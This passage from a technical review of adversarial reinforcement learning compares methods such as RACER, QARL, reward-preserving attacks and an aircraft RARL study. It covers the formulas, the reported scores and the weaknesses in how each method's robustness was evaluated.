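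$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\big(r_{\text{con}}+R(s)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{con}}$ is the controller's reward. For the walker, one part of $R(s)$ is the amount by which the torso's height falls below 1.2. If the torso sinks to 0.9, that part is 0.3, and the adversary loses 0.3 times a weight.

Wu and colleagues describe this as weakening the attack when the robot is already in danger, but the formula does so only indirectly. The risk depends on the robot's state, so the adversary's penalty in that state is the same whatever it does next. Its incentive is to let the robot recover, because that lowers the risk at later steps. The walker's risk term also counts speeds above 2, which adds an incentive to slow a fast robot. The game is also no longer zero-sum, so an equilibrium would not guarantee the controller a minimum reward.

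The second change concerns the critics. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, to avoid excessive optimism. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary makes the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes too pessimistic. For estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ with an average size of $S$, they add the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant and $\lambda$ is 0.0001.

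As printed, this penalty is too small to matter. Suppose the two estimates are 90 and 110 and the training target is 100. The ordinary loss pulls each critic towards the target with a slope of 20, and the penalty adds only about 0.00001. The reported effect of $\lambda$ is also erratic. With changed physics, the walker scored 214 without the penalty, 264 at the chosen $\lambda$ and 205 at ten times that value. The standard deviations were around 50, so differences between seeds could explain this pattern.

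The table gives the scores of the frozen controllers under attack, as averages and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Method | Running walker | Standing hopper | Running cheetah | Balanced pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 0.6 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1.2 |
| Hand-set force schedule | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |

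RACER had the highest average on every task, but with five seeds, its leads over QARL could be due to chance. QARL did no better than RARL on three of the four tasks. RACER's walker scored 300 under attack, while ordinarily trained walkers scored 261 undisturbed, so, as with CoDRA, some of the gain seems to come from learning the task better.

Wu and colleagues also compared learning curves for adversaries whose attacks are weaker, stronger or equally strong in risky states. The reward was highest when the attacks were weaker in those states. If the adversary was active while they recorded these curves, weaker attacks would raise the reward even if the controller had learned nothing more.

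### Keeping the task solvable

A fixed limit on strength lets the adversary attack equally hard in every situation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a narrow bridge to show why this is a problem. An agent in open country can recover from a strong disturbance, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make crossing impossible. The agent should learn to take a safe detour if doing so loses little reward. But if the bridge is the only route, attacks there have to be weak or the agent can never learn to cross.

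The proposed rule allows an attack only if a well-adapted policy could still earn enough reward:

$$Q_{\text{attack}}\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{none}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\big).$$

Each $Q$ is the total reward that the best policy for that condition can earn from the current state and action. If $Q$ is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, then with $\alpha=0.6$ the rule permits only attacks under which the best policy could still earn at least 68.

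In a small grid world with a known worst case, standard worst-case planning was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. Planning with this rule at $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal.

For a robot, nobody knows the best policy for each attack, so the program uses a slightly older copy of the controller. A critic estimates the reward that copy would get at 40 attack strengths. The program finds the greatest strength that satisfies the rule, then draws a random strength that has a 99 percent chance of being below that limit. Half of the draws are below 15 percent of the limit, so the controller trains mostly against weak attacks.

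The experiments used false sensor readings on HalfCheetah, with three seeds. After 20 million steps of ordinary training, the controllers trained under attack for another 30 million. The reward-preserving controller with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than controllers trained at a fixed strength or a strength drawn uniformly at random, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. Under other kinds of attack, controllers specialised in a particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength.

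The two random methods differ in more than the solvability rule, because one draws strengths evenly and the other favours weak attacks. A version that favoured weak attacks equally in all states would show whether the rule itself helps. HalfCheetah is also an easy test. Zhai and colleagues had found it insensitive to the strength of a pushing adversary, so it may have few situations that resemble a narrow bridge. A hopper would be a harder test because it can fall.

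### An aircraft with errors in its aerodynamic model

A fixed limit can be enough if it is realistic and training lasts long enough. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to keep a small simulated aeroplane on a looping path in strong wind. The adversary altered six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. The researchers used flight data to limit how large each coefficient's error could be and how quickly it could change.

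They compared RARL with training on random errors under the same limits. They trained four controllers per setting and flew each one 1,000 times. The table gives the distance from the intended path, averaged over the controllers.

| Training | Rounds | Average distance | Greatest distance per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random errors | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
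| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 rounds, the four controllers trained against an adversary performed worst, probably because they had not yet learned to fly well under attack. After 500 rounds, each of them had a lower average maximum distance than any controller trained on random errors.

Marquis and colleagues say that these controllers generalise better to unforeseen errors. The errors in the test came from an adversary trained against a different, model-based controller, with the same limits on size and speed of change, so they were unseen disturbances within the same class, not new physics. Because that adversary never trained against the controllers being tested, their worst case could be considerably worse than the test shows. The paper does not report the controllers' errors against their own training adversaries, so we cannot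 compare those with their errors against unseen disturbances in the class. Flight tests remain future work.

### Which gap becomes smaller?

The table shows what the final tests of each method included. No study swapped adversaries between its own training runs.

| Method | Adversary in the final test | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| CoDRA | None, only constant forces | Yes |
| Dissipation constraint | None | Yes |
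| QARL | New, trained against the finished controller | Yes |
| RACER | Trained further against the finished controller | Yes |
| Reward-preserving attacks | None, only calculated attacks | No |
| Aircraft study | Trained against a different controller | No |

The best-supported benefit of limiting an adversary's strength is steadier training. Limiting strength often also raises the reward under changed physics, but a controller that has learned its task better would score higher there anyway. CoDRA is the only case above for which the gap outside the class can be calculated, and its gap was larger than that of its closest competitor.

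It is unknown whether limiting the adversary's strength narrows the gap within its disturbance class, and doing so could even widen it. An adversary that avoids strong pushes during training leaves part of the class unexplored, and an adversary in the final test could still use that part. QARL reduces this risk by making the adversary fully purposeful by the end of training, provided the controller's reward stays high enough for the schedule to finish.

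Even testing a controller against a new adversary is weak evidence of robustness if the experimenter trains only one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that a controller may look robust only because the experimenter chose poor settings for the attackers. It used 2,328 learned attackers per controller, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work on sensor attacks. According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training that many takes about 1,382 processor-hours for each method and robot, or 58 days on a single processor.
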